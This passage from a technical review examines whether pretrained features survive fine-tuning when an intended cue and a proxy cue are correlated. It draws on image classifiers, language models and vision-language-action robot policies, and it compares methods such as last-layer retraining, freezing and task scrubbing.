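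A control experiment makes some of these results less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digit alone, then fitted a new last layer to read the lower picture. The new layer distinguished 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1%, and cars from trucks with 61.4%. For clothes and vehicles, networks trained on the matched images did about as well as these controls. The information about the lower picture was probably a by-product of general image processing, much like the information Hermann and Lampinen found in untrained networks.

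### How much was there before fine-tuning?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare many networks before and after fine-tuning on the target data. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when only its last layer was retrained. Fine-tuning the whole network beforehand raised this only to 92.9%. For ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%.

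They also trained last layers to predict the proxy, which on Waterbirds is the background. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how easily the background could be decoded. Both cues were therefore decodable before and after fine-tuning, as the argument from pretraining implies.

This support is only partial. These networks saw the usual 5% of crossed images during fine-tuning, whereas those in Kirichenko and colleagues' perfectly matched runs saw none. Waterbirds also closely resembles the pretraining data, because the larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird types as classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of how well a network learns features. A cue that pretraining taught with labelled examples is about the most favourable case, because it can survive a short round of fine-tuning more easily than a cue that pretraining covered only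 in passing.

The results differ on other datasets such as CelebA, where fine-tuning made hair colour easier to read but gender harder to read in many of the models. So fine-tuning can erode a cue that pretraining supplied, even when that cue is useful for the task and the two cues are far from perfectly matched. Here it eroded gender, the proxy, which is less worrying to lose than hair colour.

For MultiNLI, pretraining provides little of the intended cue. Each example in this dataset is a pair of sentences, and the model must classify the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The proxy is a negation word, such as "never", in the second sentence. It matches contradiction only loosely, since about 16% of contradictions contain such a word, compared with 2–3% of the other pairs. Izmailov and colleagues measured both cues in four pretrained language models.

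| Cue and stage | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, before fine-tuning | 37.4% | 34.4% | 58.5% | 61.8% |
| Relation between sentences, after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Negation word, before fine-tuning | 69.9% | 57.6% | 77% | 66.4% |
| Negation word, after fine-tuning | 83.6% | 81% | 80% | 68.3% |

Guessing would give about 33% for the relation and 50% for the negation word. The two BERT models therefore started with almost no linearly readable representation of the relation, and fine-tuning had to build one. This was possible because the training data contained many contradictions without negation words. If the two cues had always matched, nothing in the data would have favored the relation over the simpler word. The "end of a level" in CoinRun, which is also a relation, may be similar.

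Pretraining still helped BERT represent the right cue, the relation between the two sentences. After training on MultiNLI from random weights, BERT-Base scored only 45.4% on the relation, which is the harder cue, and 94.9% on the negation word, which is the easier one. The pretrained version scored 73.8% on the relation and 83.6% on the negation word.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay, which the previous section suggested might gradually weaken cues that the training data don't maintain. On the image datasets, moderate weight decay made little difference to the features. With BERT on MultiNLI, raising it from 0 to 3 reduced the score for the relation from 73.8% to 66.0% and increased the score for the negation word from 83.6% to 94.4%, so strong weight decay favoured the simpler cue. But a setting of 3 is 30 times the value that Feng and colleagues used, and it lowered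 the model's ordinary accuracy by about eight points, so the result applies more to extreme settings than to normal practice.

### When fine-tuning damages the intended cue

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, found a case in which last-layer retraining works worse after fine-tuning than before it. They started from ImageNet weights, trained on images that each joined two unrelated pictures, and varied the noise in each cue. Fine-tuning improved the features when the proxy was the noisier cue and harmed them when the intended cue was noisier.

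They explain this with a two-layer linear network. During training the intended cue predicts the label with noise of size η_a, and the proxy follows the label with noise of size η_b. The best predictor for the training data gives the intended cue a share of the total weight equal to

α = η_b² / (η_a² + η_b²),

and the proxy gets the rest. If the proxy's noise is three times as large as the intended cue's, α is 0.9. If it is the other way round, α is 0.1.

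Suppose the network has room for only one feature, which weights the intended cue by α and the proxy by 1 − α. To recover the intended cue at full strength, a new last layer must multiply the feature by 1/α, which leaves the proxy's noise multiplied by (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.9 that factor is about 0.11, so the noise hardly matters. With α = 0.1 it is 9. In practice the new layer would use a smaller multiplier, which would reduce the noise but also weaken the intended cue.

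Standard Waterbirds is a favourable case by this account, because the bird always gives the right label and the background is wrong 5% of the time. Ye and colleagues argue that this made the original results for last-layer retraining look more general than they are. Their guarantee doesn't cover two noiseless cues that always match. Both noise terms are then zero, so α is undefined (0/0). The training data no longer determine the mixture, which depends on the network's starting weights, as in the two-weight model.

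In real tasks, the intended cue may often be noisier than the unintended one. For example, people are more likely to disagree about whether a comment is toxic than about whether it mentions a religion. Ye and colleagues address this by learning some features without labels, freezing them, and then training the others on the labels, so that training on the labels can't shift every feature towards the cleaner cue.

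### Does a stronger correlation make the proxy easier to read?

So far, the intended cue has mostly been the one at risk. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested what happens to the proxy as it predicts the label better. They trained small recurrent networks from scratch on strings of ten symbols. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols were the same, and the proxy was a 2 anywhere in the string. In the other, a 2 reversed the correct label, so the network needed to detect it regardless of its overall correlation with the label.

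Compression measures how easily a probe can read the proxy symbol, based on how much a network's activations shorten a description of the symbol's values. It can distinguish between networks even when a probe's accuracy is near 100% on all of them. When the symbol was irrelevant to the true rule, it became easier to read as its correlation with the label increased. When the symbol was necessary to the rule, it stayed easy to read at every correlation strength, including zero.

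They found a similar difference in RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. For the irrelevant cue, they made a quarter of the examples end in two exclamation marks, and 90% of those had the label "neutral". Compression for this cue was 47.6 after ordinary fine-tuning but only 10.2 when they balanced the data so that the marks no longer predicted the label. The probe's accuracy fell only from 100% to 97.7%. For word overlap between the two sentences, a cue that matters to the task, compression was about the same either way, at 3.5 and 3.6.

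These experiments compare models trained on different data rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, so they measure how fine-tuning strengthens a proxy, not whether the version learned in pretraining survives. The correlation in the RoBERTa tests was also imperfect. Still, the results suggest that a proxy that perfectly predicts the label is unlikely to disappear.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether they could remove one cue without disturbing the others, which is a closer test of separability than whether a cue can be decoded. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on balanced data, then repeatedly deleted the directions in its activations that a linear classifier could use to read the proxy. Removing the exclamation-mark cue had little effect on the main task. Removing the word-overlap cue took about 300 rounds and left the model much worse at recognising high-overlap pairs in which the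 second sentence didn't follow from the first. Although the overlap cue could be decoded, the model had apparently combined it with other information the task required.

### A thin wrapper over old capabilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, come closest to the experiment that the third premise requires. They made two cues match perfectly during fine-tuning and probed for both cues before and after it.

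Their model was a small transformer with about three million parameters. In pretraining it learned several tasks on strings of the letters a, b and c, including counting how often a particular letter appeared in the last 40 positions. They then fine-tuned it to count only b's. They varied the share of fine-tuning strings, from none to all, in which the number of b's was exactly one more than the number of a's. At 100%, the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. The count of b's is the intended cue, and the count of a's is the proxy.

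They also varied how much the model practised counting b in pretraining, making b the letter to count in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of counting problems. After very little practice, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings that kept the pattern. With more practice, it learned to count b properly even when most of the fine-tuning strings fitted the pattern, though Jain and colleagues claim this only for cases when some of those strings broke it. Practice with the intended cue therefore helped the model learn to use it, but a few strings that broke the pattern may still have been necessary.

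The probes were linear classifiers on each layer's output, and Jain and colleagues tested them on strings without the pattern. In most conditions they could read the count of a about as well as in the pretrained model, including after fine-tuning on perfectly matched counts. It became harder to read only when b had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested. (These rates were about 10 and 100 times lower than the average rate in pretraining.)

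This is evidence that an old feature can survive fine-tuning on perfectly matched cues. However, Jain and colleagues base their conclusion on the count of a, the proxy. A model that counts the a's and adds one uses that count for every answer, so we would expect the count to survive. The harder test for the argument from pretraining is whether the count of b survives in a model that no longer uses it.

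Jain and colleagues call the small change that fine-tuning makes a "wrapper", because it sits on top of a capability that otherwise stays the same. For example, "add one" is a wrapper on counting a's. To look for the wrapper, they used examples of the old task to find the neurons that most interfered with counting a's. In models with little earlier practice at counting b's, removing just 5 to 15 of these neurons restored much of the old ability and damaged the new one, at least at the lower learning rate.

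Further support comes from transformers whose weights were set directly to carry out a counting program. After fine-tuning on perfectly matched counts, these models kept attending to the letter "a" at both learning rates. When the counts were not forced to match, a higher learning rate did change what the models attended to.

In the revival experiments, the models were fine-tuned a second time, on the original task of counting a's. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in pretraining, even after perfectly matched fine-tuning, and in about 3,000 steps when b had been rare. A comparison model that initially counted b's needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate to learn to count a's. Fast relearning shows that the model's weights were still close to a good solution, but it is weaker evidence than a probe, because the extra training may rebuild a missing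 feature.

In a more realistic version, Jain and colleagues took models with 91 million parameters that wrote children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One method removed every story with a twist from the data and labelled some of the remaining stories as if they had one. Only 12% of the resulting model's stories contained a twist, but after 300 steps of training on the original kind of data, 81% did. A model that had never seen a twist needed 3,000 steps to reach 81%. At the lower learning rate, probes also recovered almost as much information about twists as before fine-tuning. Like the counting experiments, these measure how well old features survive, but they train the model to suppress a behaviour rather than to choose between two matched cues.

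### Comparing activations before and after

More recent work compares a model's activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 narrowly fine-tuned language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about baking, for example, and others had learned to give risky financial advice.

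The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

δ(x) = h_fine-tuned(x) − h_original(x).

It then averages δ over the texts at each of the first five positions. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average differences pointed to words about its subject. Adding these differences to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text like its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect.

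This method measures the appearance of something new, not the survival of old features. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the difference between their activations after fine-tuning is

h_original(x₁) − h_original(x₂) + δ(x₁) − δ(x₂).

If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every input, the last two terms cancel. The trace may then be very easy to read even though every contrast between inputs is unchanged.

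The average can also hide a large change. In the worked example from the previous section, fine-tuning changed the activations from (a, b) to (4a + 3b, b), so δ = (3a + 3b, 0). Over balanced data, δ averages to zero, even though the cosine between the two cue vectors rose from 0 to 0.95. To find out whether a contrast survived, researchers would need to compare δ, before averaging, between inputs that differ in one cue.

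Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, look for individual features that fine-tuning has changed. A crosscoder is a network that learns a shared dictionary of features for two models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors gives a rough measure of where a feature belongs:

R = ‖d_original‖ / (‖d_original‖ + ‖d_fine-tuned‖).

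A value near 1 means the feature is specific to the original model, a value near 0 means it is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a value near ½ means both models have it. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which are small compared with everything the models share. Kassem and colleagues therefore reserve most of the dictionary for features that aren't shared and train those features to predict the activation differences. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, they found features that could strengthen or weaken the fine-tuned behaviour when added to or subtracted from the activations.

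In principle, R could show that an old feature was lost, as well as that a new one appeared. But it compares only the vectors' lengths, so a feature with R = ½ could still point in a different direction after fine-tuning. The argument from pretraining is also about what stayed the same, which isn't the method's focus.

In one test, Kassem and colleagues add a feature's vector to the original pretrained model's activations to see whether it already produces the behaviour there. If it does, fine-tuning probably made an existing direction more active instead of creating a new one. This would fit the wrapper account, but it would be evidence about a direction that fine-tuning made more prominent, not about the cue most at risk in matched data, which is the one that fine-tuning gives the model no reason to use.

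## What happens when a pretrained model is fine-tuned to act?

The models in the previous section still produced labels or text after fine-tuning. Controlling a robot requires motor commands, which captioned pictures don't contain, so fine-tuning a pretrained model to act has to change more of what it does. Robot data are also usually much narrower than pretraining data.

### How a vision-language-action model works

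A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a vision-language model (VLM), a network pretrained on images and text for tasks such as answering questions about a picture. The VLA receives camera images and a written instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". An image encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a vector called a token, and a transformer processes these tokens together with the words. The model then produces a short series of movements, receives new images, and repeats the process.

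Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain how developers get movements out of a VLM. Some divide each movement into discrete values and assign a token to each, so that the model predicts movements in the same way as words. This makes the robot slow. Others add a smaller network, called an action expert, which reads the VLM's activations and produces continuous movements. To train it, they mix a correct movement a with random noise ω,

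a_τ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω,

where τ is between 0 and 1, and the expert learns to predict the difference ω − a. In use, the expert starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in small steps until a movement remains.

The action expert starts from random weights, so it makes large errors early in training, and gradient descent corrects them partly by changing the VLM. A random output layer causes feature distortion in the same way. Driess and colleagues found that robots followed instructions worse when gradients from the action expert reached the VLM. When they told a robot running π0, a VLA with an action expert, to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

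### Why robot data tie the instruction to the scene

People usually collect robot data by repeating one task many times in one scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that the scene then almost determines the instruction. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the robot can learn the task without using the instruction. The instruction is the intended cue and the scene is the proxy.

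They express the problem as a bound on information:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left-hand side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction left after seeing the image. This uncertainty is zero if each scene has only one instruction, so the instruction can't improve the prediction of the action. With two equally common instructions per scene, the instruction can provide up to one bit of information about the action.

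To see how much this matters, Lian and colleagues trained VLAs with and without instructions and compared their success rates in simulation. They used RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, and LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks divided into four suites.

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
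| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has a single task, so the scene alone identifies the instruction. The Goal suite is the only one that pairs the same scene with several instructions, and the only one where a robot fails without instructions. A high score on the other suites is therefore little evidence that a robot understands what it is told.

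Models trained with instructions can also learn to do without them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave an empty instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that had been trained with instructions. Its success rate fell only from 99.2% to 96.0% on LIBERO Object, but from 98.8% to 12.0% on LIBERO Goal. They could decode the instruction from the activations of all five VLAs they examined, but in four of the five, the instruction had less influence than the image whenever the scene alone identified the task.

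### Evidence that action training damages visual knowledge

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA, with PrismaticVLM, the model it was built from. They showed both models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked "Do you see" followed by the object's name, and recorded the activations at that name. They plotted the activations from the middle layers with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The three kinds of object formed separate clusters in PrismaticVLM but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. OpenVLA's attention, a measure of which parts of the input the network draws on, was also more scattered and often missed the object.

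The plots suggest that the distinction between the objects has gone, but they can't establish it. t-SNE is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours and doesn't preserve directions or larger distances. If action training adds a lot of variation unrelated to the kind of object, that variation can determine which points are neighbours. The clusters will then overlap in the plot even if a linear probe could still separate them, as it could separate the two nearly merged cues in the earlier worked example.

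Kachaev and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise 100 classes of photograph from the image features of several versions of OpenVLA. Accuracy was 79.9% before fine-tuning on a new set of robot tasks and 77.5% afterwards. Most of the information therefore remained, although they describe the reduction as substantial. These results don't directly contradict the plots, because they come from a different part of the network and from a model that had already had robot training before the fine-tuning.

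*Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines the same image features with t-SNE plots and probes. In both OpenVLA and π0, ordinary action training blurred the clusters, and probes did much better on features from a training method designed to preserve pretrained representations. The plotting method therefore doesn't account for all of the damage seen in these encoders.

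Kachaev and colleagues also built a test of visual knowledge called VL-Think. A simulated robot must put a carrot on the board that shows, for example, a star or a particular traffic sign. The carrot is always easy to grasp, so failures should mostly come from trouble choosing the board. Because PrismaticVLM can't move a robot, the researchers instead asked it whether the right board was visible and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. The last column is for a version of OpenVLA trained with a remedy described below.

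| Type of board | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Weather icon | 62% | 32% | 27% |

The colour score did not drop, but most of the others did. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that this is because colour is useful for controlling a robot and appears throughout robot data, unlike weather icons and traffic signs. This fits the theory that fine-tuning maintains the features that are useful for fitting its data. On that theory, a model could lose the distinction between two cues that always appear together in fine-tuning, because it never needs to tell them apart.

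However, the comparison cannot show whether OpenVLA forgot the symbols or never connected them to its movements. PrismaticVLM answered in words and OpenVLA by moving, so OpenVLA might have recognised the weather icon and still moved to the wrong board. If there were three boards, as the possible answers suggest, its scores on several tasks were no better than guessing, which either failure could explain. The researchers also did not control which cues matched in the robot data, so the experiment measures general forgetting, not what happens to two perfectly matched cues.

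Their remedy adds a second objective to action training. They pass each image through a frozen vision model, the teacher, and reward the VLA for keeping its own activations similar to the teacher's:

L_total = L_action − λ · (1/k) Σⱼ Sim(uⱼ, zⱼ).

Here zⱼ is the teacher's vector for image patch j, uⱼ is the VLA's vector for the same patch after a fixed network converts it to the same size as zⱼ, and k is the number of patches. The network has to stay fixed because, when the researchers trained it too, it could satisfy the objective by itself while the VLA's activations hardly changed, and the results were generally worse.

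With 1,400 demonstrations, alignment raised success with unfamiliar objects from 49% to 61% and with reworded instructions from 74% to 83%. It slightly lowered success, from 23% to 20%, on tasks where the object moved partway through. Probe accuracy rose to 82.1%, above its level before fine-tuning, so alignment adds some of the teacher's features as well as preserving old ones. As the table shows, it improved results on colour and shape but helped little with most of the symbols that OpenVLA had trouble with.

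### Knowledge that survives without controlling the robot

Results were more encouraging in a test where fine-tuning always paired the two cues. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a successor to π0 with broader pretraining, on 80 to 100 demonstrations of each task. In one task, several mugs stood at random places on a table, and every demonstration showed the robot putting the green one on a plate, with the instruction "put green mug on plate". The demonstrations were therefore consistent with either following the instruction or always fetching the green mug. At test time, the researchers asked for the red or blue mug.

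In other tasks, the demonstrations always used the same side. For instance, they might always show the robot picking up the right-hand cup, and the robot would then receive the instruction "put left cup to box". Huang and colleagues call it lock-in when a robot repeats the trained behaviour despite a new instruction.

During fine-tuning, the DeLock method penalizes changes to the image encoder's pretrained weights, which preserves distinctions that the training data don't involve. The rest of the model learns through small LoRA additions.

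The other part works at test time and changes no weights. At each step in generating a movement, the model makes one prediction for the instruction it was trained on and another for the new instruction. The robot then follows

v_trained + w·(v_new − v_trained),

where w sets how strongly to amplify the difference. For example, let positive numbers stand for movement to the right. Suppose the trained instruction, "right cup", gives 1.0 and the new one, "left cup", gives 0.8. Without amplification (w = 1), the robot still goes right. With w = 10, the result is 1.0 + 10 × (−0.2) = −1.0, and it goes left. But if both instructions give exactly 1.0, no value of w will change the movement. Prompt contrast can only amplify a distinction that the model still makes.

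The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials with new instructions, for each task.

| Version | New object (3 tasks) | New side (3 tasks) | New label and side (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt contrast without the penalty | 9, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Penalty without prompt contrast | 17, 18, 15 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Frozen image encoder with prompt contrast | 16, 14, 13 | 2, 11, 8 | 4 |
| Penalty with prompt contrast | 19, 19, 17 | 11, 13, 14 | 13 |

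When given the trained instructions, the versions without the penalty or without prompt contrast succeeded in at least 16 of 20 trials on each of these tasks, so training performance would not have revealed the difference.

For new objects, a penalty that kept the encoder close to its pretrained weights was almost enough. The model could find a red mug and use its new skill on it, despite having been trained on that skill only with a green one. For new sides, the model trained with this penalty succeeded only with prompt contrast. Prompt contrast adds no new knowledge, so the model must have kept some distinction between the two sides that was too weak to determine its movements. Without the penalty, prompt contrast didn't help on those tasks, so the distinction had either disappeared or become too weak to amplify.

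The demonstrations may explain why the results differed between objects and sides. The green mug appeared all over the table, so the robot had to find it by sight, and it could use the same skill to find a red one. In the tasks with sides, the robot could learn a fairly fixed movement. Understanding the word "left" wouldn't help much if the rest of the network had learned to go right regardless of the instruction.

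The scores for new sides should be read with some caution, because a robot that picked one of two cups at random would succeed in about 10 of 20 trials if it never dropped one. A version of π0.5 trained on a much larger robot dataset scored 11 on the new cup instruction, and Huang and colleagues describe its behaviour as similar to random switching. Their own method, DeLock, scored 14 on that task but only 11 on another. A further test makes random switching a less likely explanation for DeLock's results. When they replaced "right" with the meaningless "write" in an instruction about plates, the robot went back to the left plate it had been trained on. DeLock also requires someone to know which instruction the robot is locked into.

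### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, examined a model's internals to find out how a model can retain knowledge that doesn't control its behaviour. They used LIBERO tasks in which each requested object had its own place in training, so going to the object meant going to its usual place. Then they made the object trade places with another one. Five of the six VLAs they tested closed the gripper almost only at the old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

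A second change showed that the models had learned different proxies. The researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the target of the scene's original task, as if the instruction hadn't changed. π0, π0.5 and a related model, π0-FAST, mostly went to the place where the newly requested object had been during its own training task. These three responded to the instruction, but they linked a word to a place instead of finding the object in the picture.

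To see whether the models could still find the object, the researchers measured attention from the words naming it to each part of the image. In PaliGemma, the VLM from which all three π models started, attention followed an object when it moved. It still did in π0.5, but not in π0 or π0-FAST, which had lost this ability during their broad robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO. So whether a cue survives depends on both the intermediate training that turns a VLM into a general robot policy and the final fine-tuning.

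Attention alone doesn't prove that a model uses the information it attends to, so Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network. The action expert can get the instruction directly, or through image tokens that have attended to the object's name. In this test they counted only 29 of π0.5's 200 trials as clear successes, because a different shortcut would also have led to some of the moved objects. Blocking the route through the image reduced the clear successes from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route increased them to 64.

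π0.5 was therefore already using its ability to find the object, but a stronger link between the word and the old place usually overrode it. With the objects in their usual places, the model reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials even when the direct route was blocked. Ordinary tests would hardly reveal that the direct route was doing any harm, because both routes led to the same place. In π0, blocking either route produced no successes, as we would expect if the ability itself had gone.

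The researchers turned these measurements into a correction. Let v be the model's usual prediction, v_g the change due to the route through the image, and v_d the change due to the direct route. The robot follows

v + α·v_g − β·v_d,

which strengthens the first and, with β = 1, removes the second. On a set of tasks with moved objects, this raised π0.5's rate of reaching the target from 22.0% to 52.6% and its rate of completing the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Amplifying the effect of the whole instruction, without separating the routes, could have strengthened the link to the old place as well.

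### When the camera angle gives away the task

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained a range of vision-language-action models (VLAs) on the same small dataset to see how much the choice of pretrained model matters. The models differed in many ways, including the robot data they had already been trained on. The dataset contained two LIBERO tasks in which a robot must pick up a bowl, each from a different place. Each task always appeared with its own camera angle, so the angle and the instruction matched perfectly. The crossed inputs paired each instruction with the other task's camera angle.

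A trial counted as a shortcut when the robot went for the bowl that matched the camera angle. When the angles differed most, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. Replacing SmolVLA's VLM with a different one generally made its results worse, and the version with PaliGemma was the most prone to shortcuts. Of the VLMs tested, Qwen2.5-VL had the best average on standard benchmarks, but the VLA built on it still often followed the camera angle.

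SmolVLA completed only 10% of the crossed tasks. In most trials it avoided the shortcut, which led to the wrong bowl, but still failed to carry out the instruction. π0's behavior fits the definition of goal misgeneralization given earlier because it competently pursued the wrong goal, whereas SmolVLA's failures were mostly due to a loss of competence.

Gerigk and colleagues also devised a way to predict shortcuts without running the robot. They average the final-layer activations of the tokens that represent movements to get a vector h(x) for each crossed input x. Then they compare it with two reference points from the training combinations. One, c_task, is the average for the combination with the same instruction as x, and the other, c_cue, is the average for the combination with the same camera angle. The action margin is

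m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The margin is −1 if the activations match those for the instructed task, +1 if they match those for the camera angle, and 0 if they are equally far from both. Across 21 cases (seven models at three differences in camera angle), the average margin and the shortcut rate had a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order.

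The action margin measures activations just before the model produces a movement, so it is a measure of which cue is winning rather than which cues are present. To see where the contest is decided, the researchers used attention knockout. In one layer at a time, they stopped the movement tokens from reading the image, the instruction or each other, and calculated

Δm = m_full − m_knockout.

A positive value means that the blocked source had been pushing the model towards the shortcut. In the early layers, the image pushed every model examined this way towards the camera angle. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to push the movement tokens back towards the right task. This correction was weak in models prone to shortcuts and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

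Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to predict the task from the image tokens alone. It reverses the classifier's gradient before it reaches the image features, so training changes those features to make the task harder to predict. The instruction then becomes the more reliable guide to the task. The table shows results with and without task scrubbing at the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs.

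| Model | Success on crossed inputs | Shortcut rate | Success on matched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with an older VLM | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Task scrubbing worked in only two of the three runs with π0.5. On a real robot, the researchers paired left and right targets with cups of different colours and added a blue towel to the background in one of the two tasks. The SmolVLA with an older VLM followed these visual cues in every crossed trial, but followed the instruction in every one when trained with task scrubbing. The researchers trained only one model for each condition.

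After training, linear probes could still identify the task from the image features, so task scrubbing hadn't erased the camera angle. It had made the angle a less convenient cue to learn from by continually changing how the network represented it. Penalising attention to the image was less effective. The penalty gave the instruction more than 90% of the measured influence in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials.

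This remedy depends on information that the demonstrations alone don't provide. Its designers know that the image shouldn't identify the task, and they build that into the training objective. They can do so because one cue is in the picture and the other is in words. A coin and the end of a level are both in the picture, so the same method couldn't determine which of them to suppress. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the method's strength for each model by measuring success on crossed inputs, and they don't yet have a reliable way to choose it from matched inputs alone.

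### Why freezing helps some models and not others

If action training damages useful features, freezing them is the obvious precaution, but results range from total failure to no loss. Driess and colleagues report 0% success when they froze a VLM and trained only the new action expert. *Don't Blind Your VLA* reports success rates between 1% and 5% with only OpenVLA's image encoder frozen. But Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, found that freezing the whole VLM during fine-tuning lowered success by at most six percentage points in three recent versions of GR00T, another family of VLAs.

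The information in the frozen features partly explains this. The VLM in the experiment by Driess and colleagues had never seen robot data, and they argue that its features lacked information needed for precise movements. Chand and Villa Floran instead froze VLAs that had already been trained broadly on robot data. Even π0 and π0.5, whose scores dropped most, succeeded about 74% of the time on LIBERO Spatial, 23 points below their scores with full fine-tuning. On the longer tasks, freezing lowered π0's success rate from 85% to 30% and π0.5's from 98% to 47%.

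The difference between the two families may come from how the action expert learned to use the VLM. GR00T's developers kept the VLM largely frozen during robot training, so the action expert learned to work with fixed features. In the π models, both parts changed together, and fine-tuning may still rely on changing both. Chand and Villa Floran note that the families also differ in data, architecture and size, so this is only a correlation. For example, GR00T's action experts are considerably larger, which leaves more parameters to train when the VLM is frozen.

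Which part is frozen also matters. *MAPS* tested this on two VLAs, each on a different benchmark. Both models process images with two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The table gives average success on tasks like those in training and on new ones.

| Frozen parts | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, new | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83% | 2.5% |
| Both image encoders | 20.0% | 15.0% | 92% | 2.3% |
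| DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 33.6% | 89% | 3.0% |
| SigLIP only | 31.0% | 29.7% | 73% | 1.0% |
| Early language layers | 0.0% | 2.2% | 91% | 4.5% |
| All language layers | 0.0% | 1.2% | 29% | 1.5% |
| Everything pretrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19% | 0.3% |

Freezing the image encoders mostly helped, but freezing all the language layers was disastrous, presumably because those layers have to learn to turn visual input into movements. Freezing only the early language layers led to almost no success on SimplerEnv. It gave the best result on new LIBERO tasks, but success on those tasks was so low throughout that the differences mean little. These results don't explain why freezing OpenVLA's image encoder failed completely in the study by Kachaev and colleagues. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the frozen features no longer matched the changing action components, but π0.5 still performed reasonably well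 with a frozen encoder in the lock-in experiments.

Several methods try to get the benefits of freezing without its drawbacks. The penalty in DeLock outperformed a frozen encoder on every new instruction, perhaps because it lets the encoder make small adjustments. Grover and colleagues use two image encoders and freeze only one, copying the encoder first if the model has just one. OpenVLA already has two, and freezing one raised success from 35.0% to 55.6% in scenes similar to the training data. When they also trained the model on ordinary image-and-text tasks and wrote its movements as strings of digits, freezing one encoder made almost no difference in familiar scenes (78.5% with freezing, 78.2% without) but helped a little in altered ones (76.6% with freezing, 73.1% without).

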